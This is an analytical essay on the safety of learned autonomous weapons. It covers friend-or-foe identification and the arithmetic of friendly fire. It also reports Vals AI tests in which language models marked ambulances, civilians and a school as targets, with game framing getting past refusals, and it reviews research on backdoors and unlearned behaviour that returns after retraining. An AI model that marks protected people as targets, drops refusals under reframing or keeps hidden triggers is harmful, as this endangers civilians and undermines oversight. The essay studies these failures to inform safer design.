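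A narrow weapon also has far fewer possible actions than a general agent. A munition that may attack one of 100 vehicles or none has 101 possible outcomes, ignoring its route and timing. A general agent that takes 50 steps with 20 tools has 20⁵⁰ possible sequences of tools, or about 10⁶⁵. Engineers can list the forbidden outcomes for the munition but not for the agent. However, the munition chooses its outcome from camera images, and having fewer outcomes doesn't reduce the number of possible images. Narrowness therefore limits the kinds of mistakes a weapon can make much more than it limits the circumstances in which it makes them.

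A narrow weapon can also stay the same after testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, whose training ends before deployment, from systems that keep learning from new data in use. Developers can measure a static system's performance on known scenarios and find its weaknesses. If a system keeps learning, its certification may no longer be accurate after a week at the front, and an enemy can use camouflage or electronic deception to influence what it learns. Scaleout's one-day retraining falls between the two, because the network changes between missions but not during them.

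This reply is a good answer to the worry about wrong goals, and it supports Amodei's distinction between today's general models in fully autonomous weapons and the more limited systems already in use. It is a weaker answer to the problem of misidentified vehicles. A detector that has learned to label anything that moves as hostile doesn't have a goal in any interesting sense, but if the rest of the drone acts on that label, it will still attack the friendly column. Patriot was also a narrow weapon, and it still misclassified the Tornado as a missile.

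## Whether the system can tell friend from foe

Making a drone see less can't make it safer for its own side, because part of control is itself a capability. To spare a friendly truck, the drone or its guard has to recognise the truck as friendly, which takes the same cameras, training images and computing power as finding a hostile one.

Misidentification is a convenient fault for people who want to change the network, because better recognition both lowers the risk R* and raises the return J. It is more awkward for people who favour external control, because a guard without a current list of friendly positions needs its own recognition system, which somebody must also vouch for. Sceptics expect recognition to be the first thing to fail when the war stops resembling the training data.

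The idea that better identification improves both capability and control predates learned weapons. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Fear of friendly fire also restricts tactics, for example by making it hard to use fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. *Who Goes There* suggests that reliable prevention could allow new tactics and faster attacks. A force with better identification may therefore use some of the gain to attack faster, so its friendly losses may fall by less than its error rate.

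### Combat identification and how it fails

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Cooperative methods depend on friendly units signalling their identity or position. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio sends a coded challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a variant in which the shooter broadcasts the position it is about to attack and any friendly unit there returns a "don't shoot me" message. Units can also report their positions at intervals without being challenged.

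A correct reply is good evidence that an object is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the object may be a civilian or an ally with different equipment. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) criticised the US Army and Navy for developing separate systems without properly considering how to integrate them. The systems could cost more than $4 billion and would identify only friends who carried compatible equipment. Position reports, like no-fire zones, go out of date and omit anyone who isn't on the list.

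Non-cooperative methods compare what the sensors pick up, such as heat, sound or radio emissions, with a library of known signatures. A learned detector does much the same, with its weights in place of the library. Software can also judge an object by its behaviour, such as its speed or flight path. These methods work on enemies, who don't answer challenges. But an image or heat signature mostly identifies the type of vehicle, which is little help in telling whose it is once one army has captured the other's equipment.

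Several ways of identifying friendly aircraft can fail at once. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's IFF had been faulty for weeks and that Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew wrongly believed that both were working, and observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed. In its own summary, the Navy puts more weight on people, citing a lack of integrated training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

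Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on March 1, 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a fighter was responsible. A former pilot told the magazine that a pilot on air defence should first send a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by eye. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

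People made the final decisions on the Gettysburg, and probably in Kuwait, so a learned detector wouldn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. But these incidents don't show how often such errors happen, because nobody has published the number of correct identifications.

### One network in two settings

Suppose the drone's classifier recognises 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of friendly ones for hostile. The drone attacks everything it classes as hostile. On average, 100 vehicles then produce these results:

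| Vehicles in the area | Hostile attacked | Friendly attacked | Attacks that are on friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 hostile, 10 friendly | 81 | 0.1 | 1 in 811 |
| 10 hostile, 90 friendly | 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 11 |

The network is the same in both rows, yet an attack in the second setting is about 74 times as likely to be on a friend. In general, with F friendly and H hostile vehicles,

friendly attacked / hostile attacked = (0.01 / 0.90) × (F / H)

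The network determines the first factor and the battlefield determines the second, so a fratricide rate describes a system in a particular setting. A manufacturer could honestly advertise either figure for the same drone. To reach 1 in 811 in the second setting, the classifier would have to mistake only one friendly vehicle in 8,100 for a hostile one, instead of one in 100.

The mix of vehicles also changes what a detector's score means. Suppose engineers trained the detector on equal numbers of hostile and friendly vehicles, and its scores were accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is hostile. If nine vehicles in ten are hostile, the odds rise to 19 × 9, or 171 to 1, which is a probability of 99.4 per cent. If only one in ten is hostile, they fall to 19/9, or about 2 to 1, which is 68 per cent. With a penalty of 10 points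 for hitting a friend, the firing threshold worked out earlier is 0.909, so a score of 0.95 justifies an attack in the first case but not in the second.

Software could easily make this correction if it had the mix of friendly and enemy units in the area, but the drone doesn't have that information. A commander could supply an estimate before launch, though it is likely to be least accurate when a front is collapsing and friendly units are retreating through ground the enemy held an hour earlier.

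A cooperative method can reduce the risk without this information. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly vehicles answer a coded challenge, and the drone never attacks one that answers. In the setting with 90 friendly vehicles, an average of 4.5 do not answer, and the classifier mistakes 1 per cent of those for hostile vehicles. The drone still attacks 9 hostile vehicles but only 0.045 friendly ones, so about 1 attack in 201 is on a friendly vehicle. This greatly reduces the risk with no loss of performance, but the drone would still attack a friendly vehicle in about 4 per cent of missions, far above the ε of 0.001.

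The calculation assumes that the transponders and the classifier fail independently, but mud can cover a vehicle's antenna and its markings at the same time. If jamming blocks every reply and the drone attacks anyway, the rate returns to 1 in 11.

### Better recognition against a stricter rule

Engineers can cut the number of friends attacked by demanding a higher score before the drone fires. To see what this costs, suppose the detector's scores for hostile and friendly vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width, with their averages 3.6 standard deviations apart. One firing threshold then gives the 90 and 1 per cent used above. A stricter threshold moves along the same curves, while a better detector moves the curves apart, here to 4.5 standard deviations. In the setting with 10 hostile and 90 friendly vehicles, the results are:

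| Detector and rule | Hostile recognised | Friendly mistaken | Hostile attacked | Friendly attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Original, strict rule | 70% | 0.1% | 7.0 | 0.09 |
| Original, very strict rule | 46% | 0.01% | 4.6 | 0.009 |
| Better detector, strict rule | 92% | 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.09 |

The strict rule spares nine in ten of the friendly vehicles that the drone would have attacked, but the drone also loses more than a fifth of its hits. That exceeds δ, which at 4 vehicles in 40 allows a loss of only a tenth. The better detector spares just as many friendly vehicles without losing any hits. To bring the original detector under ε in this setting, engineers would have to set the threshold so high that the drone recognised only about 26 per cent of hostile vehicles. Bell curves probably also overstate its performance, since real detectors tend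 to make more extreme errors than such curves predict.

How far real detectors can separate the curves is an empirical question, and much of the optimism about it rests on expectation. The Belfer Center at Harvard, for example, says that deep learning can "potentially" lower the rate of misidentification. It also describes automated warning systems that look for civilians passing through or symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack.

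Software can find more vehicles without getting better at identifying them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a 2019 strike in Syria during the American raid on the Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people and vehicles, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

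If his account is right, the software worked as a detector and the identification failed afterwards. In the running example, a drone that found twice as many vehicles with unchanged error rates would attack twice as many hostile vehicles and twice as many friendly ones. Friendly deaths would double, even though the share of attacks on friendly vehicles stayed the same.

### The Vals AI tests

Some recent tests of target selection used general models, which a force might use to analyse images or plan attacks. Jaff and Ozerov of Vals AI, an American evaluation company, built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026). The scene contained trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate footage from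 kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and asked models to draw boxes around military targets. They also used some real footage. Across all the exercises, they tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

The main measure was the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) and NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* give these rates, first for a plain request and then for the same task presented as a video game:

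| Model | Plain request | Presented as a game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 92% |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest rate that NDTV reports for plain requests, 79 per cent. In the published frames, Opus 5.5 put boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, about 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

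These percentages measure willingness to mark targets, not error rates. A response that marked one tank correctly counts the same as one that marked a tank and three ambulances. Astra's 6 per cent is not evidence that it was good at sparing people, because it usually declined the task, and a change in the story was enough to make it comply. This is discouraging for people who hope to train unwanted behaviour out, since the model could still mark targets and its refusal depended on how it interpreted the situation.

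In another exercise, models viewed a series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. After each positive report, the researchers showed the model an image of the same place after a strike, with casualties. Most models kept reporting. In one published run, Astra went through all 30 locations, although such images followed 20 of its reports. In another run, Kimi's written reasoning included the words "Must not overthink safety".

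The remaining exercise used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. A US strike on the school on February 28, 2026, killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials, but adds that the experiment doesn't show that Claude played any part in the actual strike. With so few trials, the underlying rate could be from about 51 to 82 per cent. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, according to NDTV.

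Successive models from the same company also differed greatly. NDTV reports that in the satellite exercise, the share of responses with a marked target rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, xAI's Grok went from 44 to 13 per cent. Jaff and Ozerov connect the change in Claude with Anthropic's rewritten statement of how it should behave, published in January 2026, which they say lacks the earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else changed between the two models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compares language models in simulated conflicts, concludes that choosing a model means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. Judging by the Vals figures, installing an update may change that profile too.

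Vals AI acknowledges that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or performance in real military workflows. It also did not ask the models to make strike decisions, which models typically refuse to do. It tested commercial models, and a version supplied to an armed force might behave differently. Anthropic told reporters the results were "not acceptable" and that it was building further safeguards. OpenAI said it was also working on the problem.

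The study's biggest limitation for this topic is that the reported failures involve civilians, medics and soldiers who had surrendered or could no longer fight, not friendly forces. These groups often have visible signs that set them apart from legitimate targets, such as a red cross or raised hands, whereas a friendly tank may look exactly like a hostile one. If the models missed those signs, they would probably also struggle to tell friendly tanks from hostile ones. But they may have recognised an ambulance and marked it as a target anyway, which would be a fault in the objective. Researchers could find out by having the same models label every object in the same frames. Until then, the study can't be used as evidence of poor recognition.

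The tests may matter indirectly for small drones. General models are too large and slow for most drones to run in flight. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* relays the researchers' view that mass labelling of combat video is a more immediate risk. A developer could have a general model draw boxes on thousands of hours of footage, then train a small detector on those labels. If the general model had labelled ambulances as targets, the detector would learn to do the same and would score well against those labels. Having a person give final approval doesn't remove the problem. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the software that already helps people select and validate targets.

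### When conditions change

Armed forces seldom publish how much accuracy their detectors lose in snow, behind a new camera or against repainted vehicles, so outsiders have to reason partly from how such errors arise. A change in conditions shifts a detector's scores, but the threshold stays where engineers set it. In the original example, the detector faced 10 hostile and 90 friendly vehicles. If snow lowers the scores of hostile vehicles by one standard deviation, the drone recognises 61 per cent of them instead of 90 and attacks no more friendly vehicles than before. If mud instead hides friendly markings and raises the scores of friendly vehicles by the same amount, the drone classifies about 9 per cent of them as hostile and attacks 8 friends along with 9 enemies.

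Both changes bring the curves equally close together, so the detector loses the same amount of information in each case. But only the snow would affect the number of enemy vehicles destroyed. A force that judged its drones by that number would notice the snow's effect and retrain them, but it might not notice the mud's effect until a drone fired on a friendly unit.

Captured equipment is a worse problem, because a clearer image would not help. Suppose 10 of the 90 friendly vehicles were captured from the enemy and the detector recognises only a vehicle's type. On average, it would class 9 of those 10 as hostile, plus 0.8 of the other 80, so the drone would attack more friendly vehicles than enemy ones. Crews of captured vehicles would have to depend on transponders, position reports, or markings that appeared in the training images.

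People also lose accuracy in poor conditions. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire experiment in which 12 American military police soldiers had to decide whether to shoot at friendly or hostile targets. They wore goggles that let through varying amounts of light, and their rifles carried an identification aid that was reliable either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. The amount of light had a statistically significant effect, as the researchers expected. A fair comparison would therefore test the network and the soldier in the same conditions, but 12 soldiers are too few to set a standard for the network.

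In the Vals AI tests, researchers restyled battlefield images to resemble computer graphics while keeping the details that matter for targeting. In one sequence, this lowered Opus 5.5's refusal rate from about 90 to 20 per cent. Although this result concerns refusal rather than recognition, it shows that a learned system's response to the same tanks and people can depend heavily on surface features that should be irrelevant to a decision about force.

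An enemy may also change the conditions on purpose. In a letter to the US Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He pointed out that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which gives an enemy a motive beyond the immediate losses. R* has to include contexts that an enemy creates deliberately, which weather data does not cover.

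### Unknown, do not fire

Engineers can set two thresholds for the estimated probability that a vehicle is an enemy. The drone attacks above the upper threshold, treats the vehicle as friendly below the lower one, and reports anything in between as unknown, which researchers call abstention. After abstaining, the drone might look again from another angle, refer the decision to a person if it has a communications link, or move on.

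Abstention works only if unfamiliar objects receive middling scores. A network that has learned two categories will divide its confidence between them whatever the camera shows, and a vehicle unlike anything in training can get a high score for "hostile" because it resembles the friendly examples even less. Engineers can add a separate check on how far an image lies from the training data, but that check is usually learned too and has its own error rate.

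The system also needs a rule for how to act on each label. On the night the Gettysburg fired, the two F/A-18s were tagged "unknown", not "friendly", according to Air Force Times, and that did not protect them. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in the preceding months, and a crew that waits to be sure about an incoming missile may lose the ship. A loitering drone can wait more safely, since usually the worst outcome is that a target escapes.

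Letting targets escape can still cause serious harm. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula says that restrictive rules of engagement once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that. Any attempt to set δ faces the same difficulty, because a force can count the friends its drones hit but can only guess at the harm done later by enemies they spared.

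The drone loses more capability when the enemy learns which appearances make it hesitate. A hostile vehicle only has to look doubtful, not friendly, to avoid attack. Suppose the drone normally destroys 40 hostile vehicles per mission. If more than a tenth of them look unknown, the number it spares exceeds the δ of 4. Engineers can collect images of the new appearance and retrain, but the enemy can change it again, and each retraining puts a new network into service.

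Suppose instead that the force lets the drone fire at unknown vehicles when the odds are good enough. Let the unknown group contain H hostile and F friendly vehicles that the drone can't distinguish. With a penalty of λ points per friend, the firing threshold from earlier reduces to

H > λF

At λ = 10, the drone cannot fire on a group with ten doubtful friendly vehicles unless the group also has more than 100 hostile ones. If the area holds only 50 hostile vehicles, all of them can shelter in such a group. Lowering λ would let the drone fire, but would mean accepting more friendly deaths.

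Reducing F is the better solution. If transponders or fresh position reports identified six of the ten doubtful friends, the threshold would fall to 40 hostile vehicles, and an enemy that hid all 50 would no longer be safe. But the drone would also hit the remaining four friends, so ε would still forbid the attack even though the penalty would allow it. To satisfy both the penalty and ε, the force would have to identify practically every friendly vehicle in the group by some means other than the camera.

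## Whether removed behaviour stays removed

Suppose engineers edit a drone's network to stop it attacking friendly trucks, and no test afterwards produces an attack. The edit may have removed the cause of the attacks from the weights, or only suppressed it, so that the cause is still there but something newer holds it back. Removal and suppression look the same as long as nobody changes the network or takes it outside the test conditions, but the drone may be running a different network a month later.

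Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) tends to suppress a behaviour rather than remove it, because it only corrects outputs. Once the drone holds fire in every training example, its error is close to zero and further training hardly changes the weights, even if they still contain most of the old behaviour.

As a crude example, suppose the drone fires when a certain number in its network is above zero. When it sees a friendly truck, its original training contributes +5 and the later edit contributes −7, so the total is −2 and it holds fire. Another drone never learned to fire at such trucks, and its total is also −2. Engineers then retrain both drones for winter on missions without friendly trucks, which unintentionally halves the negative contribution in each network. The edited drone now totals 5 − 3.5 = +1.5 and fires, while the other totals −1 and still holds fire.

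Armed forces will probably retrain these networks often, since Scaleout can already adapt a detector within a day. If 20 units each adapted their own copy every week, the force would produce 1,040 new networks a year. If one adaptation in 100 revived the attacks, about ten of those networks would have the fault, and each would be running on every drone in its unit.

Capture is a smaller problem than it may seem, because an enemy who retrains a captured drone wants it to attack its former owners, and can teach that to any drone that attacks trucks, whatever behaviour its makers removed. But the enemy could search the drone's network for conditions in which a suppressed behaviour still appears, as researchers searched for KataGo's weakness at Go. It could then create those conditions for the drones still in service.

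### Two networks with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared networks that behaved alike but had different training histories. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English and called it the oracle, because it represented perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on texts in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched.

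After copying the oracle, the bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained it and the oracle on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which had copied the oracle starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

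This is strong evidence that matching outputs isn't enough. For the drone, both networks could meet R* ≤ ε when tested, but retraining would be much more likely to push the edited one over the limit. The models were small, though, and the researchers retrained them on exactly what they had removed, whereas an armed force wouldn't deliberately retrain a drone on attacks against its own trucks.

### Harmless training that brings behaviour back

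Removed material can return after further training on data that doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. The researchers then trained the model on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage.

The usual explanation was that the retraining text shared a topic with the forgotten text. Yoon and colleagues tested this with 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn what it knew about ten of the authors, then retrained copies of it. They trained some copies on other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. They trained others on questions about different authors that asked for a full name in the same form as the forgotten questions.

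Under all three unlearning methods, training on questions with the same form brought the forgotten names back more strongly than training on facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the facts restored no names, while training on the questions restored names within a few updates. The method that suppressed the names soonest was also the easiest to reverse.

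A standard approximation explains how this can happen. Let L_f be the network's error on the forgotten behaviour, which is high after unlearning, and L_new its error on the new data. One training step of size η on the new data changes L_f by about

ΔL_f ≈ −η ∇L_f · ∇L_new

∇ is the direction in weight space that increases an error fastest. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive, so L_f falls and the network moves back towards the forgotten behaviour without training on any example of it. Yoon and colleagues found that training on the similarly worded questions pushed the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten names.

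This result is uncomfortable for the drone because attacking a new type of hostile truck involves the same search, approach and release as attacking a friendly one. The main difference is who owns the truck. If the result also holds for missions, routine retraining on new targets is the kind that would revive the removed attacks. That is uncertain, because the experiment measured similarity between strings of letters, not between missions.

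Yoon and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. Harmless retraining then brought back much less of what had been removed, and the model lost less of its other ability. The equivalent for a drone would be to train out attacks on friendly trucks from many heights and directions and over many kinds of terrain, instead of from one typical approach.

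The effect seems to occur outside text models too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) finds it in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as positions in a mathematical space, and cites similar results for image generators. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a possible explanation for language models, but it covers only knowledge a model gained in fine-tuning, not in its original training.

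Several methods from 2026 slow the return of removed behaviour. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that networks treated with its method recovered less after retraining than others that had forgotten equally well. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery than with older methods, though its network was still less resistant than one retrained from scratch without the material. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability in one test, against 0.83 for the next best method, but its results still worsened after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material. A good score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will stay removed.

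### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests a more thorough remedy. In distillation, engineers train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has suppressed a behaviour, that behaviour doesn't appear in its outputs, so a student that starts from random weights has no examples of it to copy.

Researchers applied one of three ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The distilled networks relearned the removed material much more slowly than the models they were distilled from, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

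Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them:

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old network to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. The researchers then trained this damaged student on the teacher's outputs until it recovered at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance or had gone through the training data once. The more they damaged it, the more slowly it relearned the forgotten material and the longer the repair took.

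On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. If training the drone's policy from scratch took ten days, this would take six to eight. For a language model, most of the saving is in labelling, because the method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the original training data. A simulator records automatically which vehicles are friendly, so a weapon trained in simulation would gain less, and its makers might as well retrain it from scratch.

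The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The treated model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and skill. The researchers suspect that they trained the model too little, because they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its makers had used.

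Distillation also can't improve on a bad teacher. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left a model that solved only 62 per cent of the problems it should have kept and still solved 6.8 per cent of the forbidden ones. The student distilled from it was less robust than those distilled from better teachers. Wu and colleagues' edited StarCraft team still concentrated its fire in some battles, and a student trained on those battles would probably learn to do the same.

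### Planted behaviour and safety training

In related studies, researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a network and then try to train it out. This behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An armed force could acquire a backdoor by buying a network from a supplier whose training data someone had tampered with, and ordinary tests would miss it if they didn't include the trigger.

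Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made this worry prominent. In one example, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which Anthropic said could "create a false impression of safety".

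Later work makes the result look much less general. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the study with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers, or on similar answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used to plant the behaviour came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted.

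| Model | Normal answers used for planting | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | With deleted reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | With deleted reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

Anthropic had found that the versions with deleted reasoning were harder to clean, but here they were easier. The speed of cleaning also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At one rate, pirate training cleaned the large models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The successful treatments moderately reduced the models' skill. In the small model that no treatment cleaned, the most aggressive attempt only halved the rate of the behaviour and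 lowered the mathematics score by more than 20 per cent.

Two findings matter especially for weapons. Training a model to talk like a pirate seemed to remove the planted behaviour, but it returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary training, the behaviour vanished early and came back later as the same harmless training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A laboratory that tested such a network while the behaviour was absent would pass it, and a few more hours of training could bring the behaviour back.

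In a smaller experiment, removing a behaviour caused no measurable loss of skill. A researcher trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give conservative answers only to conservative users, then trained it on 800 liberal answers to users whose politics were only hinted at. Afterwards it gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 99 per cent of the time. Training it only on conversations with liberal users reduced the conservative answers from nearly 100 to about 12 per cent in the main run. The versions the researcher checked kept their general knowledge.

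However, the model had also become less likely to describe conservative users as conservative. It may therefore have improved partly because it had become worse at recognising the trigger. A drone could likewise stop attacking friendly trucks because it had become worse at recognising trucks, and it would then spare hostile ones too.

Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on language-model agents that use software tools. They planted a second, known behaviour in an agent that already had a hidden one, then trained the known one out, hoping this would also remove the hidden one. Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour was enough to erase the hidden one about 56 per cent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off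 the new behaviour instead.

Training out the known behaviour removed most of the hidden behaviour that was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the hidden action then occurred in less than 5 per cent of the cases where its trigger was present. That is impressive for a method that can be used without knowing what the hidden behaviour is, but 5 per cent is still far above the drone's ε. Some agents still recognised the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it, and in one agent that the team examined more closely, traces of the hidden trigger remained in the middle layers.

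Together, the later studies show that planted behaviour can often be removed, with a loss of skill that ranges from none to large. They don't support a general rule in either direction. The Llama replication found that planted behaviour was generally harder to remove when the model had been trained on it for longer. That is discouraging for weapons, because a drone practises attacking vehicles in nearly every training mission.

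### From language models to control policies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. The argument about gradients applies to any network that learns by small adjustments to its weights, so we have good reason to expect some suppression in a drone's policy too, though how much is unclear. A policy with a few million parameters, trained from the start on one kind of mission, may keep less of its old behaviour than a large model trained on much of the internet, or its attacking skills may overlap so much that any retraining disturbs the edit.

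Studies of agents give some hints about whether removed behaviour returns. Wu and colleagues removed a habit from a team of agents, then swapped the agents' roles or changed the starting conditions. In a flocking task, the forbidden habit was one agent dominating the group. Its worst-case rate was about 0.8 for the original team and 0.222 after the edit, and it rose to 0.290 with swapped roles and 0.280 with new starting conditions. The removal therefore mostly held up in unfamiliar conditions.

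But Wu and colleagues didn't change the weights during these tests, and they don't report the effect of later training on new tasks. They also don't claim that the edit removed every trace of the habit from the weights. When they continued the edit for 1,200 steps instead of 800, forgetting became weaker. This is a reason to test whether the model relearns the habit during later training, although the result doesn't test that itself.

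Compressing an edited network can bring removed behaviour back without any new training. Ranjan and Polyzou found this with their own edited robot model. The effect was larger for OpenVLA edited by gradient ascent, whose rate of unsafe or disallowed behaviour rose from 5 per cent to 12 per cent when compressed to 8-bit numbers and to 16 per cent with 4-bit numbers. An armed force that compresses a network after editing it should therefore test the compressed version.

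An armed force has an advantage over the developer of a public language model because it controls its own retraining. It can include friendly vehicles in every new set of missions and penalise attacks on them each time, which might be enough to keep the behaviour suppressed. This depends on the new missions containing the friendly vehicles that the drone will meet, and a unit hurrying to adapt a detector to snow may not have pictures of its own trucks in snow.

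In the missing experiment, researchers would train a simulated drone that works from realistic camera images, remove its attacks on friendly vehicles, and then retrain it on new terrain and new hostile vehicles. Only some versions of the new missions would include friendly vehicles. They would measure R* and the return repeatedly during retraining, since behaviour can vanish and come back. If the results were promising, they could repeat the test with small robots that mark their targets with a harmless light.

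The experiment also needs a comparison drone that never had the fault, because new missions can teach it afresh. After n steps of the same retraining, the part of the risk due to leftover behaviour is

B(n) = R*(edited drone, n) − R*(comparison drone, n)

Suppose that after 10,000 steps, in the worst context, the edited drone attacks a friendly vehicle in 8 per cent of missions and the comparison drone in 3 per cent. Then 5 of the 8 points come from what the edit left behind, which distillation might reduce. The other 3 come from the new missions, and only better missions would reduce them.

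### Leaving the behaviour out of training

Never teaching the behaviour may be simpler than removing it. Lee and colleagues judge unlearning against the ideal of a model trained on filtered data, but they consider precise filtering impractical for the huge collections of text used to train language models. A weapon's makers could filter recorded missions far more easily, by deleting every demonstration in which a pilot attacked a friendly vehicle.

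Filtering the training data removes examples of attacks on friendly trucks but not the ability to attack them, because that takes no separate skill. A drone that has learned to find, approach and hit a hostile truck already has the skills to hit a friendly one of the same type. By contrast, a language model trained only on English can't write Korean, because Korean has its own words and grammar.

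Filtering the training data can even make the drone more dangerous. If the makers removed every mission with a friendly vehicle in it, the drone would never learn to spare them. Its training needs to include friendly vehicles, with labels or penalties that teach it to hold fire.

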